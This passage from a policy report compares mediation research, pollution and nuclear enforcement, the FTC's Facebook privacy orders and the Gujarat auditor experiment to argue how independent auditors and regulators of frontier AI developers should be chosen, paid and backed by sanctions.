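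Several researchers have disputed the argument. Rauchhaus (2006) argued that impartial mediators can reveal information in some circumstances. In his data, both biased and impartial mediators had some success in reaching agreements, but impartial mediators had more. Beber (2012) concluded that bias should make a mediator less effective at revealing information.

The second premise is also weaker when the mediator expects to work again, because a mediator who is caught exaggerating may lose the next case. *Research on Bias in Mediation* (Svensson, 2013) makes a similar point about mediators from within the society at war, who have a strong reason not to lie to either side because they will have to keep dealing with both afterwards. Fear of being caught can also help keep an auditor honest.

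Kydd's argument also matters less when the mediator has evidence. Rohner cites theoretical work by Fey and Ramsay (2010), who found that a mediator's actions can affect the outcome of a crisis only if the mediator has its own source of information about the two sides. If a mediator can produce satellite images or intercepted orders, the listener can examine those instead of judging the mediator's claims by its motives.

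In the data used for *Elusive Peacemakers*, Svensson's dissertation, settlements were more likely when biased mediators took part, while neutral mediators had no association with success. Svensson explains the success of mediators who favour the government by arguing that governments fear rebels will exploit any recognition or power they gain from a settlement. Rebels can ease this fear by accepting a mediator close to the government. Such a mediator makes the rebels' promises more credible without anyone having to learn anything new from its advice, so the reason biased mediators succeed may not be the one Kydd gave.

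Svensson also found that biased mediators tended to produce agreements with more of the provisions researchers associate with lasting peace, such as power-sharing and outside security guarantees. But mediators who favoured governments were more likely to arrange amnesties for the government side. These amnesties may have made peace easier but let people escape punishment for abuses. A friendly auditor could make a similar trade by helping a company agree on a repair while saying nothing about how the fault arose.

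The findings on biased mediators conflict. Duursma found that a biased African mediator reduced the chance of success. Svensson thinks neutral mediators still have a role, such as getting talks started, and that coalitions of neutral and biased mediators can be effective. Menninga's later study supports a different mixture, in which each side has a mediator close to it. In civil wars between 1989 and 2005, such balanced efforts were more likely to produce an agreement, but only when the team was small. Their effect on whether the agreement stopped the violence did not follow the pattern she expected.

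Kydd's neutral mediator favours neither side but strongly wants a settlement, so it would not count as a neutral auditor. His argument therefore gives no reason to appoint biased auditors. It does show the problem with an auditor who favours nobody but badly wants the launch to go ahead, or wants to keep good relations with the company. People outside the company would discount a favourable report from such an auditor, much as Kydd's warring sides discount the mediator's advice to concede.

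The argument also helps in judging reports from auditors with a known bias. A report is more convincing when its conclusion goes against the auditor's preference. When OpenAI and Anthropic assessed each other's systems, for instance, praise for the rival was more believable than criticism. Similarly, a finding of danger is more convincing from an auditor who is friendly with the company, and a finding of safety from one of the company's critics. A regulator could appoint one of each and take seriously what they agree on. Where they disagree, it would need evidence it could check itself.

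### When the mediator also decides

A government could also give one body both roles, so that the official who investigates a model can block it. McGillicuddy, Welton and Pruitt (1987), in *Third-Party Intervention*, tested a small-scale version of this idea at a community mediation centre. Some people received ordinary mediation. Others knew that if they failed to agree, either their own mediator or someone who had taken no part in the mediation would make a binding decision.

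People whose own mediator might decide the case were less hostile and worked harder to solve the problem than people in ordinary mediation. The effect was weaker when someone else would decide the case. This is some evidence for combining the roles, since people seem to behave best towards someone who may soon have power over them.

Someone who expects the mediator to rule on the case has reason to appear cooperative, but also to hide whatever would damage their position. In a dispute between neighbours, each can contradict the other's false account, but in an audit the company holds most of the evidence, and the people who could contradict it usually work there. An engineer who would tell an auditor about doubts over a model's filters may not tell an official who can immediately cancel the launch.

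Mediation is useful partly because it is confidential. Rohner describes theoretical work in which a mediator who can keep confidences achieves better results than the two sides can by talking directly. A promise of confidentiality means little if the mediator will later rule on the dispute, because the mediator can't forget what a party has admitted. Separating the auditor from the enforcer only partly solves this problem, because an engineer who knows that the auditor passes everything on will be as guarded with the auditor as with the enforcer.

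The experiment therefore suggests that if the roles are separated, companies may cooperate less with an auditor who has no power to punish them. A regulator can reduce this problem by making clear that it will penalize any company that obstructs an auditor.

### How far the comparison with auditing holds

Mediators work by consent. In the definition Rohner uses, the sides seek or accept a mediator's help without resorting to force or invoking the authority of the law. An audit backed by an enforcer does invoke the law, and the company cannot dismiss the auditor at will. Such an auditor is more like the United Nations weapons inspectors in Iraq, who had a legal right of entry and the threat of force behind them, than like any peace mediator. Voluntary audits, which developers can refuse or end, are closer to mediation, so research on how mediators gain trust is most relevant to them. A mandatory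 auditor can do part of its work without the company's goodwill.

Governments also have more control over companies than outsiders have over the sides in a civil war. Rohner notes that national sovereignty limits outside enforcement in the short run, whereas people higher up in an organisation can quickly impose a decision on those below. He adds that armies keep their strength secret, while well-run organisations keep records of their main activities. A regulator with legal powers can therefore guarantee more than a mediator can, and an auditor with access to the records can learn more. Both differences favour combining enforcement and neutral auditing in AI oversight, provided the law grants that access and the regulator is willing to act.

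Even within mediation, comparing strong and weak mediators is unreliable because they work on different cases. UCDP, the conflict data programme at Uppsala University, explains the problem by comparing a hospital with a student health centre. More patients die in the hospital, but only because sicker people go there. Menninga notes that mediation is used in the most difficult conflicts, which would make it look less effective than it is.

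The record of powerful mediators may overstate what pressure can do. Rohner cites Beardsley (2009), who found that disputes handled by mediators without leverage differed systematically from other disputes, often because stronger mediators were not interested. If stronger mediators avoid cases with poor prospects, weaker ones will fail more often even if their methods are just as good. Selection also affects the record of mediators from within the society at war, who Svensson found tended to take on the easiest conflicts available.

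Rohner concludes that none of the studies he reviews on mediators' styles and identities establishes cause and effect, including those on leverage and bias. Researchers cannot randomly choose which wars a superpower mediates. Comparisons of voluntary AI audits would have the same problem, because the companies that invite auditors may already be more careful. A rule covering every developer would remove that distortion, but researchers would still learn slowly because there are so few companies to study.

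The studies also mostly measure the wrong thing for judging AI oversight. Many count a signed agreement as success, but a developer and an auditor who agree on a false safety claim have failed, and an auditor who reports a fault that the company denies may have done what the public needed. Svensson, a mediation researcher, argues in *International Mediation Bias and Peacemaking* that the field's usual measures, which count settlements, changes in behaviour or the implementation of agreements, overlook whether a deal resolves the issue the sides were fighting over.

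A company's continued compliance is more like a lasting peace than a signed agreement. Studies of whether peace lasts give less support to pressure alone than studies of whether agreements are signed do. Reid's result on credibility leverage, in particular, favours mediators who know the conflict well and show that they are committed to the process. Menninga's finding that strength and softer leverage work best together is about the signing of agreements, so it is weaker evidence that a similar combination would keep a company honest for years.

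## What regulatory enforcement shows about mixing inspection and sanctions

Regulators of pollution, nuclear power and consumer privacy have to keep companies compliant for decades, which is harder than getting one agreement signed. They also record inspections, violations and fines, so researchers can see how companies responded to enforcement.

### Persuasion first, with sanctions in reserve

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ayres and Braithwaite tried to settle a long dispute over whether companies obey the law only under threat of tough sanctions or can be persuaded to comply. They argued that a regulator needs both sanctions and persuasion, and that the order in which it uses them matters.

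Ayres and Braithwaite's *Responsive Regulation* (1992) describes the regulator's options as a pyramid. At the wide base, where most of the work happens, officials explain the rules and try to persuade the company to comply. If that fails, the regulator sends a warning letter, then seeks a civil fine, then prosecutes. At the narrow top, it suspends the company's licence and finally revokes it. Moving to heavier sanctions as non-compliance continues is called escalation. Once the company fixes the problem, the regulator returns to persuasion.

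Regulators start with persuasion partly to save money. *Responsive regulation*, on Braithwaite's website, describes the lower steps as cheaper, less coercive and less interventionist. Persuasion also suits a company that broke a rule out of ignorance or by mistake. Fining such a company at once may make a cooperative manager resentful, and the manager may then have lawyers check every answer to the regulator. A company that has ignored both advice and a warning also has little basis for calling the eventual fine unfair.

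The lower steps of the pyramid work only if the company believes that the regulator will use the upper ones. *Responsive Regulation* calls this kind of regulator "The Benign Big Gun" in a chapter title. The regulator also needs the middle steps. If it can only revoke licences, a company that files a report late can ignore its letters, because the company knows it won't lose its licence over a late report. An AI regulator that could only ban models would have the same trouble with a developer that skipped one of its promised tests. A regulator with a full range of sanctions can always threaten a next step small enough to be believable.

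In *Limits on Violence; Limits on Responsive Regulatory Theory*, Braithwaite (2014) later narrowed the claim that having severe sanctions at the top of the enforcement pyramid makes regulation rely more on persuasion. He argued that violence at the top can be counterproductive. No one proposes violence against AI companies, so the case for a strong top sanction in AI oversight largely stands.

Ayres and Braithwaite also worried that officials who deal with the same companies year after year might come to see things as the companies do, or might hope to work for them. According to Braithwaite's website, regulation without a third party "will be captured and corrupted by money power". The remedy in their book, tripartism, gives public interest groups the same information as the regulator, a seat at the negotiations and the same right to bring a case.

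Such a group, for example an environmental organisation that openly wants less pollution, is not a neutral auditor. In the theory, it watches the regulator and acts if the regulator does nothing, whereas an auditor supplies facts that both the group and the regulator need. In the deterrence condition set out earlier, an auditor mainly raises the chance that someone finds a violation, and an outside group raises the chance that someone acts on the finding. AI oversight could use both, provided that auditors may share at least some findings with people outside government.

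### Testing the theory

*Consequences of Tit-for-Tat Enforcement* calls the pyramid arguably the most influential model of regulatory enforcement to emerge in recent years. Nielsen and Parker (2009) noted in *Testing responsive regulation in regulatory enforcement* that the theory grew out of much evidence about real regulators, but that researchers had rarely tested it as a whole.

One difficulty is that the theory can mean two things. In what Nielsen and Parker call the "tit for tat" version, the regulator gets tougher when a company resists and forgives it when it reforms. In the "restorative justice" version, the way officials treat people matters more. They listen, show respect and try to get the company to accept responsibility. A regulator could do one without the other, for instance by escalating consistently while treating everyone with contempt.

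Parker and Nielsen studied how Australian businesses saw the national competition regulator, the ACCC. Seeing it as a threat somewhat influenced how businesses managed compliance. Seeing it as both strong and fair improved both their attitudes and their conduct. That supports the theory of responsive regulation, but only a minority of businesses saw the ACCC as a responsive regulator.

These results rest on businesses' perceptions, and a company with a good record may think well of its regulator because of that record. The more useful finding may be that few businesses noticed any responsiveness, even though Braithwaite had been a part-time commissioner of the ACCC's predecessor and his ideas were known there. A regulator that wants its restraint to earn cooperation has to make sure companies can see both the restraint and the harsher action it could take instead.

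### Promises made freely and under threat

Much of AI safety still depends on developers' promises about their own conduct. *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) examines when companies keep such promises, using a sample of US industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) then offered reduced penalties to companies that looked for their own violations, reported them and committed to keep policing themselves. Some facilities improved after making this commitment, and others changed little.

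Facilities were more likely to keep their commitments when regulators heavily monitored them and their competitors, and when they had made the commitments without an explicit threat of sanctions. Short and Toffel explain the effect of threats by companies' motives. A company that volunteers can treat compliance as its own policy, while one that signs to escape a threat may feel that signing was enough.

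Regulators do not threaten companies at random, so some of the difference may come from the companies themselves. Facilities with a poor compliance history were significantly less likely to keep their commitments. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation cannot replace deterrence-based enforcement.

For frontier AI, this suggests that a regulator should inspect all developers regularly but avoid threatening a particular company to get safety promises. Inspecting competitors seems especially important, because a developer that keeps a burdensome promise needs to know that its rivals are not quietly breaking theirs. If a developer has already broken promises, a regulator would do better to give it binding orders than to trust it again.

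### Escalating penalties for repeat polluters

The Clean Air Act also provides something close to a large-scale test of the pyramid. Under the system used until 2014, the EPA classed plants as compliant, regular violators or "high priority violators", whose violations were particularly serious or repeated. Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer (2020) estimated the effect of this escalation in *Escalation of Scrutiny*.

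The working paper that preceded the published article describes how the system treated a large oil refinery in Texas. In 2011, workers closed a valve that should have stayed open, and the resulting leak released benzene and other pollutants. The refinery became a high priority violator. In 2012, regulators fined it twice as much for a minor release as they had for similar releases before the leak. More releases and more scrutiny followed until the refinery made two investments in pollution control, including much better monitoring equipment. It returned to ordinary scrutiny in 2013.

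The working paper's data cover 107,705 plants in seven polluting industries from 2007 to 2013. Blundell and colleagues found that regulators treated the three groups very differently.

| Status of plant | Chance of an inspection in a quarter | Chance of a fine in a quarter | Average fine per quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| In compliance | 8.5% | 0.15% | $40 |
| Regular violator | 23.4% | 2.75% | $610 |
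| High priority violator | 39.6% | 11.9% | $8,050 |

Part of the difference reflects the plants' behaviour, since high priority violators also commit new violations more often. But plants also behaved as if the label itself cost them the same as an extra $10,900 in fines each quarter, possibly because it damaged their reputation and their relations with people nearby. For a time, the EPA also kept a watch list of high priority violators that were slow to fix their problems. It intended the list for internal use, but reporters obtained it through freedom of information requests, and the publicity seems to have brought pressure from local politicians and environmental groups.

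Investing in pollution control burdened a plant about as much as a $480,000 fine, so plants had good reason to put it off. Regular violators invested in 4.9% of quarters and high priority violators in 17.5%. A high priority violator that had not invested in the previous quarter always kept that status. One that had invested returned to full compliance 49% of the time and became a regular violator 26% of the time.

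Blundell and colleagues simulated what would happen without escalation. In the simulation, the EPA charges similar violators the same fine and collects the same total as before. In the published article, they estimate that pollution damages would then rise by 164%, and that keeping damages at their existing level without escalation would require 519% more in fines. Limiting damages with less in fines is valuable to the EPA because bankruptcy law, legal caps and political pressure all limit what it can charge.

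Escalation helps in the model because plants differ in ways that the regulator cannot act on. A plant with cheap repairs makes them while fines are low, but one with expensive repairs may wait until it becomes a high priority violator and the higher fines make the repairs worthwhile. The regulator does not need to know in advance which plants are which.

The estimated benefit of escalation depends heavily on how plants' costs differ. In a simpler version of the working paper's model, where all plants have the same average costs, removing escalation raises damages from $1.54 million to $1.87 million per plant per quarter, or by about 21%. In the version where costs vary, damages rise to about $4 million, with a wide margin of error. Escalation lowers damages in both versions, so the direction of its effect is more certain than the size. Making escalation steeper by doubling the fines for high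 priority violators would reduce damages by less than 3%.

Escalation does too little to deter first offences, because the regulator keeps early fines low so that it can raise them later. This drawback is more serious for AI than for air pollution. Blundell and colleagues also simulated fines equal to the damage caused by violators' extra pollution. In the simulation, pollution damages fell by 13% and the share of plants that were regular violators fell by about half, but the average fine was 182 times as high.

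A gradual pyramid therefore suits late reports, missing records and careless tests, but a regulator would have to start near the top for a violation as grave as releasing a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. The theory allows this, since Braithwaite describes starting at the bottom as a presumption.

### More inspections in Gujarat

Fines work only if inspectors find the violators, and more inspections do not always help. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports a field experiment with the environmental regulator in Gujarat. The researchers doubled the inspection rate for one group of plants and required the regulator to assign the extra visits at random. Compliance in this group rose only slightly.

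The random inspections found fewer extreme violators than the inspections the regulator chose. The regulator concentrated on the plants it expected to be dirtiest, which might receive ten inspections a year, while half of all plants received fewer than one. Duflo and colleagues used the experiment to model the regulator's decisions. In their simulations, inspections the regulator assigned reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random inspections.

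Surprise visits are more useful when the inspector can choose most of the targets. An AI auditor needs similar discretion, because a law that listed every test in advance would prevent the auditor from following up on what it learns.

Inspectors who have discretion over where to look may use it to ignore violations. Poor information about how much each plant polluted also limited the Gujarat regulator's judgement, and Duflo and colleagues found that better monitoring would reduce emissions. An AI regulator deciding where to send auditors would likewise need leads, such as incident reports and complaints from employees.

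### Nuclear power: a private inspector and a public enforcer

Oversight of US nuclear plants has combined inspection and sanctions for more than 40 years. In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Later that year, the companies that ran nuclear plants set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a federal agency, kept the power to license plants, fine their owners and shut them down.

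INPO sends a team to each plant about every two years. Some members work at other nuclear plants, so they know good practice from daily experience. The team watches operators at work, interviews staff and grades the plant. The reports stay confidential, but INPO has some leverage of its own because the chief executives of other nuclear companies learn how each plant did, and the industry's mutual insurer considers the grades when it sets premiums.

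The companies accept this partly because they share the consequences of an accident. Joseph Rees called his 1994 history of INPO *Hostages of Each Other*, because another serious accident anywhere could have turned the public against every plant. Federal law also makes all reactor operators help pay compensation if the damage from one operator's accident exceeds that operator's insurance.

Shared interest was not enough at Peach Bottom, another plant in Pennsylvania. Rees describes how INPO warned the owner, Philadelphia Electric, for years about how the plant was run, with little effect. In March 1987, the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO then criticised the company's leadership and recovery plan, and top executives left in 1988. The plant restarted in 1989. The NRC's order made the problem impossible for the company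 to ignore, and INPO's criticism of its management was credible because it came from people who ran reactors themselves.

The NRC has its own resident inspectors at every operating plant, and its staff can read INPO's evaluations. Since 2000, it has graded the significance of its findings from green to red and responded to worse results with more inspections and stronger orders, an approach close to Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid. Because the NRC does not rely on INPO for evidence, INPO can withhold much of what operators tell it from the public without leaving the regulator uninformed.

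Two sets of inspectors can miss the same fault. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten through the steel of the reactor vessel's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressurised water. Neither INPO nor the NRC had caught the corrosion. In late 2001, NRC staff had drafted an order to close the plant for an inspection of the lid, but the agency let the plant run until February. The NRC's inspector general later concluded that the agency had done so largely to spare the owner the cost of an early shutdown.

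American reactors have run far more reliably since the 1980s, but it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from this arrangement. Over the same period, plants also got better equipment, more experience and new owners, and there was no group of American plants outside INPO to compare them with. Peach Bottom is stronger evidence, because the inspector's warnings had little effect before the shutdown and the company's leadership changed after it.

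### Facebook: an assessor and a distant enforcer

In 2012, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, settled charges that Facebook had deceived users about their privacy. The order, which was to last 20 years, required Facebook to run a privacy programme and hire an independent professional, whom the FTC had to approve, to assess the programme every two years. The FTC had no resident inspectors at the company. Facebook had to send it the first assessment, but could keep the later ones unless the agency asked for them.

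The accounting firm PwC carried out the assessments. In its report on the two years to February 2017, it concluded that Facebook's privacy controls were working effectively. During that period, Facebook had learned that an academic had passed data from a personality quiz to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. The quiz app had collected information about its users and their friends, and Facebook later estimated that up to 87 million people might have been affected. The FTC later alleged that Facebook had also let some app developers keep access to data about users' friends long after it announced an end to such access.

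The assessment was poorly suited to finding either problem. PwC examined a statement by Facebook's management about its privacy controls and tested whether those controls operated as described. It could find that a control worked without learning what app developers did with the data. In this report's terms, PwC came closer to checking Facebook's paperwork than to auditing its claim that users' data was safe. The FTC confirmed in March 2018 that it was investigating, after newspapers had reported on Cambridge Analytica.

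In 2019, Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion and accept a stricter order. The assessor must now gather its own facts, take samples and run tests, and may not rely primarily on what management says. Facebook may not mislead the assessor, and the FTC can remove an assessor as well as approve one. The assessor also reports every quarter to a committee of independent directors.

The second order also reduced the FTC's dependence on a report every two years. If someone compromises the data of 500 or more users, Facebook must report the incident to the FTC and the assessor within 30 days. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, must personally certify the company's compliance, and a false certification could lead to civil or criminal penalties. The risk of personal penalties gives a manager who might ignore a fine on the company more reason to ask questions before signing.

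In May 2023, the FTC said that the new assessor had identified several gaps and weaknesses in the privacy programme, and that these posed substantial risks to the public. The agency proposed to stop Meta (formerly Facebook) from launching new products until the assessor confirmed in writing that the programme fully complied with the order. Meta challenged the FTC's power to change the order in this way.

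That proposal resembles a rule barring a frontier developer from releasing a model without an auditor's approval. The rule would give the auditor far more leverage, but employees might be as guarded with the auditor as with a mediator who also decides the case. An enforcer could avoid some of this guardedness by making the release decision itself after reading the auditor's report.

### Five developers and a hundred thousand plants

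Inspection and sanctions worked best together where companies knew what a bad finding would lead to and what they could do about it. A high priority violator could return to ordinary scrutiny by fixing its plant, and Peach Bottom could reopen under better management. A company has less reason to repair a fault if the penalty will stay in place regardless.

The enforcer also needed its own source of facts and the will to use its powers. The NRC had both at Peach Bottom. At Davis-Besse it lacked the most important fact and hesitated to issue an order that would have revealed that fact. The FTC could impose a very large penalty on Facebook, but it learned too late what had happened. An AI regulator that relied entirely on one auditor's reports would repeat that mistake even if the auditor were honest. The regulator therefore needs at least a small technical staff and direct incident reports.

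There are only about five frontier developers, so a regulator could keep inspectors at every one, as the NRC does at nuclear plants. Unlike the Gujarat regulator, it would not have to choose which of thousands of companies to visit, but auditors would still have to choose which of each developer's many models, safeguards and teams to examine.

Five developers cannot supply the kind of data that Blundell and colleagues had from more than 100,000 plants, and a rule may seem to work only because one company is careful. But the regulator can learn from small failures as well as disasters, including incidents like those that California alleges at OpenAI. It would have to record such incidents in a consistent form to build the history of past conduct that escalation requires.

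The EPA could close a factory without much effect on the national economy, but an order that stopped one of five frontier developers would hurt its investors and customers, and perhaps government departments that use its models. NRC officials hesitated over the cost to one power company, so an AI regulator may well hesitate over a much larger cost. It could more credibly threaten intermediate sanctions, such as restricting one risky capability or delaying one release.

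An AI version of INPO would have weaker support from the industry. Most nuclear companies in the 1980s sold electricity in protected local markets, so they did not lose customers by helping another company run its reactor safely. AI developers compete directly and guard their methods. They have some shared interest in safety because a disaster at one could bring tougher rules for all of them. American nuclear operators share that interest too, but the law also requires them to help pay for one another's accidents.

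Engineers can measure a plant's emissions and compare them with a legal limit, but AI evaluators still disagree about how to measure dangerous capabilities. An AI regulator would therefore find it harder than an environmental regulator to show that it treats companies alike.

Facebook is probably the closest comparison to a frontier AI company, because it was a single rich company whose software changed constantly and whose assessor depended on it for access. The FTC took seven years to replace its first order with one that required the assessor to gather its own facts, and did so only after journalists uncovered a scandal.

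## Who chooses and pays the auditor

Facebook hired and paid the firm that assessed its privacy programme, although the FTC had to approve the choice. In most audits, the company being audited likewise chooses and pays the auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, report what happened when they and the environmental regulator in Gujarat stopped companies from choosing and paying their own auditors.

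### The old system in Gujarat

Since 1996, Gujarat has required its dirtier plants to submit a yearly audit, on the orders of the state's High Court. The plant hires an audit firm, which visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures the pollution and sends its report to the plant and the regulator. On paper the rules were strict. Audit teams had to renew their certificates every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify an auditor for filing inaccurate reports. A plant that filed no audit risked closure and the loss of its water and electricity.

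Hardly anyone trusted the results. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant in the study, cost roughly 40,000 rupees (about $800). Plants reported paying 24,000 on average, and both auditors and plants said a report could cost as little as 10,000. At those prices, many auditors cannot have taken all the measurements. The regulator thought the reports too inaccurate to use and barely reviewed them. Industry then sued to have the audits abolished on the grounds that the regulator was not following them up, but lost the case.

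To find out how false the reports were, Duflo and colleagues sent engineers to measure the same pollutants at the same places soon after the auditors' visits. For particles in chimney smoke, auditors had reported 7% of plants over the legal limit, while the engineers found 59%. Auditors reported 73% of plants at between 75% and 100% of the limit, but the engineers found only 19% in that range. A reading just below the limit is less conspicuous than one far below it. Auditors also failed to identify some very clean plants, perhaps because inventing a number costs less than measuring. Across all pollutants, about 29% of audit readings falsely showed compliance.

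### What the researchers changed

The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. For the audits of 2009 and 2010, a random half of them came under new rules:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees per audit, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
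- Engineers from technical colleges back-checked a random 20% of the auditors' readings. Auditors knew the odds, but the visits were unannounced.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

False reports of compliance fell by about 80%, but auditors under the new rules still put 39% of plants just below the limit for particles, where the engineers found 14%. Firms that audited plants under both sets of rules at the same time reported more pollution where the new rules applied. The change in incentives therefore made the same firms more truthful, and the reform did not work just by attracting more honest ones.

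The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary), mostly because of cleaner waste water. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely rose. Duflo and colleagues trace this pattern to the regulator's penalties. When a plant exceeded the limit by more than ten times, the regulator threatened to close it or cut off its power in over 70% of cases. For plants less than 50% over the limit, it did so in under 10% of cases.

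Honest reports seem to have changed the conduct of plants that had reason to fear the regulator and to have had little effect on the others. This supports combining enforcement with neutral auditing more directly than the mediation studies do, although the experiment varied the auditing but not the penalties.

### Which part of the reform worked

There were too few plants to test each part of the reform separately, so every plant in the reformed group got the whole package, and the experiment cannot show how much each part contributed. The best clue concerns pay for accuracy, which began a year after the rest. When it started, the pollution that auditors reported rose abruptly, by about 0.26 standard deviations compared with plants under the old rules. To attribute this rise to the new pay, Duflo and colleagues have to assume that nothing else changed abruptly at that moment for only one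 group. The evidence for back-checks is weaker. Under the old rules, audit firms reported more accurately if one of their clients had recently received a surprise visit.

Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts of the reform depend on one another. An auditor whom nobody checks can pocket a higher fee or pass some of it back to the client. A central pool does little if plants can still pick a lenient auditor from it. Back-checks have little effect while lenient auditors win more business, and random assignment fails if the fee is too low to pay for the measurements. This argument rests on economic reasoning rather than an experimental result, but it is a reason not to copy only the cheapest part of the reform.

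The experiment lasted only two years, and the back-checkers might have started colluding with auditors if it had run longer. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimated its costs at $1,300 per plant and the benefits of lower pollution at $7,300. They also wrote that in every audit market they knew of, the inspected party hired its own auditor.

### Rating shopping before 2008

AI policy writers more often cite the failure of credit rating agencies, which grade how likely borrowers are to repay. Before the 2008 crash, banks turned mortgages into bonds and paid these agencies to grade them. In a practice called rating shopping, a bank could show a planned bond to several agencies, find out roughly what grade each would give it, and hire the most generous. The other agencies usually earned little or nothing. Many investors could hold only highly rated bonds, so the bank needed a high grade whether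 or not it was accurate.

Two studies that Duflo and colleagues cite suggest that the fees affected the ratings. Griffin and Tang (2011) studied one agency's ratings of complex securities built from other debts. The team that monitored existing ratings was more accurate than the team that dealt with the business side, and the gap between them predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia (2011) compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more where the agency paid by companies appeared to have more business at stake.

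In 2008, New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, got the credit rating agencies to agree to charge banks up front, so that an agency could earn something even if the bank then hired a competitor. An agency therefore lost less money by giving an honest rating, but the bank still chose whom to hire.

Caroline Siegel-Singh's comparison between AI audits and bond ratings is most apt when a certificate has legal value. According to AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, Connecticut has created a pilot in which the state may approve up to five independent verification organizations (IVOs), whose certification would help companies in court. A developer would want that certificate for much the same reason a bank wanted a top rating, and may look for the least demanding auditor.

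Careless auditing is harder to detect in AI than in bond rating. Agencies rated thousands of bonds, so defaults eventually showed which ratings had been too generous. Catastrophic AI failures should be rare, so a careless auditor could keep a clean record for years. Reputation did not protect the bond market either, even though a few large, well-known agencies dominated it.

### The developer chooses and pays

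In Hadfield and Clark's regulatory markets, each developer buys oversight from a licensed private regulator. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, would similarly require the largest developers to hire licensed IVOs. The case for this arrangement is that private auditors know the technology better than an agency does, and that competition keeps them good at auditing it. A company can also choose an auditor who already understands its systems, and taxpayers do not pay for the audits.

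In *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes IVOs, ranks OpenAI's proposal below Anthropic's and a House draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act. OpenAI would have developers hire their own auditors, without a government-licensed corps of evaluators whose finances the rules protect. Fathom is right that a licence adds something, but AI Frontiers objects that developers would typically still choose and pay the licensed auditors, who would therefore still have a reason to please them.

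A licence gives the auditor something to lose if it is caught being lenient. Gujarat's auditors also had something to lose, but they still filed false reports because they were seldom caught. A licensing body for AI auditors would therefore have to repeat some of their work, and would constantly be working against their commercial interests.

### Developers pay into a pool

Siegel-Singh thinks that companies and governments should pool the money that pays evaluators. Anthropic (2026) endorsed the idea in a June policy framework, which recommends government or pooled funding to keep evaluators financially independent of any given developer.

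An auditor loses less money over an unwelcome report if developers pay into a shared fund than if they hire auditors directly. Suppose five developers each spend $20 million a year on audits. If a developer hires its own auditor and drops it after a bad report, the auditor loses $20 million a year. If all five instead pay into a fund that supports four auditors equally, each auditor receives $25 million a year and loses $5 million of it when a developer leaves over a bad report. If the law requires developers to pay, they cannot leave the fund and the auditor loses nothing.

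The fund pays the auditor but does not determine who chooses it, and a developer that keeps the choice can still look for a lenient one. Anthropic's basic requirement is that each developer "regularly engage" at least one qualified independent evaluator, which seems to leave the choice with the developer. The framework calls the search for a lenient evaluator "evaluator shopping" and suggests a remedy.

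Pooling also leaves auditors dependent on the industry as a whole. No single company can buy a favour, but all of them gain if auditors accept a weak test that every developer can pass. If the companies run the fund, they may also keep fees too low to cover a thorough audit, as fees were in Gujarat's open market. Public money would avoid both problems, but auditors would then depend on government budgets.

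### The enforcer assigns the auditor

Anthropic's remedy for shopping is close to the Gujarat reform. The company suggests, without firmly recommending, that government agencies could rate evaluators on criteria such as the rigour of their public reasoning, then randomly assign highly rated ones to developers, particularly when the stakes are high. Ideally, it says, a government agency would be able to do the evaluations itself.

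An assigned auditor doesn't have to compete for the client's business, but it does have to please the agency that rates it. An agency that wants to avoid controversy could give low ratings to auditors who find problems, and one that wants to look tough could give them high ratings. Choosing auditors at random stops officials from picking a convenient one for a particular case, but it doesn't address which auditors are in the pool. An auditor on a flat fee also earns more per hour by doing less work, which is why Gujarat needed back-checks too.

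Random assignment works less well with few auditors. Forty-two firms audited plants in the first year of the Gujarat experiment, but if only three are qualified to audit a frontier developer, the company can cultivate all three. Changing the auditor every year would also waste much of what each one learned about the company's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments longer than a year where an auditor needs time to learn a client's affairs. But they also cite work by Max Bazerman and others suggesting that auditors who become deeply involved in a client's interests find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial.

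Paying auditors for accuracy is the hardest part to transfer to AI, because two competent teams auditing the same model can disagree far more than two teams sampling the same chimney. If pay depended on agreement, auditors would have reason to report whatever they expected the other team to say. A regulator could tie pay to checks that others can repeat, such as whether the auditor tested the right version and recorded every result, rather than to the auditor's judgements.

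Developers should be able to challenge an assignment on stated grounds, such as that the auditor knows too little or has ties to a rival. An unlimited right to object would let them reject auditors on the list until they got the one they wanted.

### An insurer does the checking

The remaining option is to require developers to carry liability insurance and let the insurer inspect them. The same AI Frontiers essay, which the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) has republished, argues for this. The insurer would be risking its own capital on its assessment, because it would have to pay the claims if it missed a danger, whereas an auditor might only suffer some embarrassment.

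LawAI also argues that insurers can have more reason to invest in safety than their customers do. A fire-resistant house also protects the neighbours, but its owner doesn't gain from protecting them and so spends too little on fire safety. An insurer that covers most of the street does gain, because it pays fewer claims when fewer houses burn. There are only about five frontier developers, so one insurer could plausibly cover most of the industry, and it might fund safety research that no developer would fund alone.

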